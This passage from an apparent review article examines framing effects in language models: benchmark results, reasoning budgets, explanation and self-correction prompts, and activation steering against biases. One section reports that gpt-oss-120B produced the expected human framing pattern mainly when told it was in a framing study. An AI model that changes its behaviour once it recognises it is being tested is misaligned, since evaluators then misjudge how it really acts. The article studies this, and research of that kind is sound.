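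Five scenarios are a narrow basis for such a surprising result, especially since Malberg and colleagues had found mostly human-like biases with the same benchmark. Kraishan notes that his models are newer and that he averaged ten answers to each prompt instead of scoring one. Each scenario's answer scale is also worth checking, because some of them run in reverse, and scoring a scale the wrong way round would produce the same sign in every model.

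The experiment also tested only modest amounts of reasoning. Kraishan requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Claude used an average of 437, 575 and 620 tokens at these limits, while GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all three. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. Recording only the limits would have suggested an eightfold increase in reasoning, even though some models barely changed how much reasoning they did.

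### Acting out a known result

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave the disease problem to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Some prompts presented the problem as a routine task, while others told the model it was part of a study of framing. Bose also wrote a scenario with the same structure about an invented logistics failure. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence describing the model as skeptical and independent-minded. The table gives the framing gap in percentage points, based on about 160 answers per version.

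| Scenario | What the prompt called it | Gap, no personality given | Gap, skeptical personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | Routine task | 2 | 4 |
| Disease problem | Framing study | 62 | −32 |
| Invented scenario | Routine task | 2 | −14 |
| Invented scenario | Framing study | 79 | −46 |

In the routine version without a personality, the model took the sure option almost every time under both wordings. It may have firmly preferred certainty, but answers this uniform could also hide a weaker response to the wording. The skeptical personality helps to check this because it lowered the share of sure choices to around 50% under both wordings, which left room for a gap. The gap in the disease problem was still only 4 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. In the invented scenario, the gap was 14 points, in the opposite direction from the one seen in people.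 These results suggest that the model has no large human-like framing effect of its own, though the added sentence may have changed more than its preference for certainty.

Naming the study changed the result greatly. The model chose the sure program 99% of the time under gain wording and 38% under loss wording. The label was the same in both versions, so the difference is still a response to wording. But the model probably knew what such studies usually find and may have produced the expected pattern. Bose points out that memorized percentages can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was larger in the invented scenario. However, the model could have produced the pattern from a general idea of how people behave in framing studies.

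Wording can also shift a model's probabilities without changing its choices. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev, which reports a probability for each option as well as a choice. In an edited framing problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 answers, so the framing gap was zero. But the probability it gave the risky option was about 11 points lower on average under loss wording, again the opposite of the human pattern. If the scenario made the risky option more attractive, this shift might lead to different choices under the two wordings.

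Some results on "framing" in reasoning models show whether irrelevant detail changes a decision, not whether rewording the same choice does. For example, *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that adding emotional stories to the prompt caused no significant shift in the decisions of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The estimates are imprecise, with margins of error of about 10 percentage points.

None of these experiments tested the same model on the disease problem, with complete descriptions and no label, with reasoning switched on and then off. That comparison would take few resources, but to be informative it would need to use several unfamiliar stories and record how much the model actually reasoned.

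### Asking a model to explain its choice

People who can't retrain a model can still ask it to explain its answer. Ge and colleagues tested this with three instructions: answer only "A" or "B", add a one-sentence explanation, or add a brief mathematical explanation. The one-sentence explanation brought most models' choices closer to the better averages, and the mathematical explanation often produced worse choices than the one-sentence explanation did. But both kinds of explanation moved Claude Haiku 4.5's choices further from the averages. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like the conversational models.

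Ge and colleagues suggest that a conversational model without mathematical training may respond to a request for mathematics with more words but no better reasoning. The order of the answer could matter too. The prompts asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, and a language model writes in order, so an explanation that follows the choice can't have influenced it. Ge and colleagues didn't test whether explaining before choosing works better. They also measured closeness to the better average, so even a clear improvement would not show that a model had become less sensitive to differences between equivalent wordings.

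Another approach is to ask a model to check its own work for bias. Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) were early to try such self-correction prompts. Chandramouli and Gernand describe the study as testing several biases, including framing, and ways to reduce them. Framing is particularly hard to correct this way because the model is usually given only one version of the problem, and nothing in that version is false. The model has to restate the same facts in other words and check whether its answer would change. The instruction that Zhang and colleagues tested covers part of this by telling the model to find both probabilities, but it still removed only a third of the changed recommendations.

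More detailed prompts helped a little in the experiment by Knipper and colleagues. The average framing score across their models rose from 0.47 with the barest prompts to 0.56 when the prompt listed the steps to take. Further guidance and background information did not raise it any more. The score measures the same ability to convert percentages, so the instructions may have helped by getting models to do the arithmetic.

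### Changing a model's internal activity

*CogBias*, by Huang and colleagues, tested both warnings in the prompt and direct changes to a model's internal activity. The warnings greatly reduced the tendency to pick the first option in a list, but average accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points on biases of judgment and by 1.1 points on biases that come from the form of information. The tests of the second group varied the order of the options rather than gain and loss wording, and neither average measures how the warnings affected framing.

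The other method, activation steering, works on the numbers a network computes as it reads a prompt:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they encourage or discourage a mental shortcut.
2. Record the network's internal activity at the end of each prompt, in every layer.
3. Average the difference between the two kinds of prompt. This gives a direction associated with the shortcut.
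4. Subtract some of that direction from the network's activity while it answers new questions.

A simple classifier used the internal activity to distinguish the two kinds of prompt with 97.8% accuracy. Steering then reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. It had almost no effect on Llama's other abilities, but Qwen lost up to 19 percentage points on tests of general ability when Huang and colleagues steered it against biases of judgment.

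The reduction is a total across many biases, so it doesn't show that framing effects fell. The prompts that defined the directions also give little reason to expect that they did. In the prompts for biases of judgment, the model was told that similar past cases were or were not a reliable guide to the future. The prompts for biases in processing information were about whether vivid events are as common as they seem. Neither contrast involves describing an outcome as a gain or a loss. A direction built from pairs such as "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" would be more relevant to framing, but subtracting it might also make the model worse at detecting when people are actually about to die.
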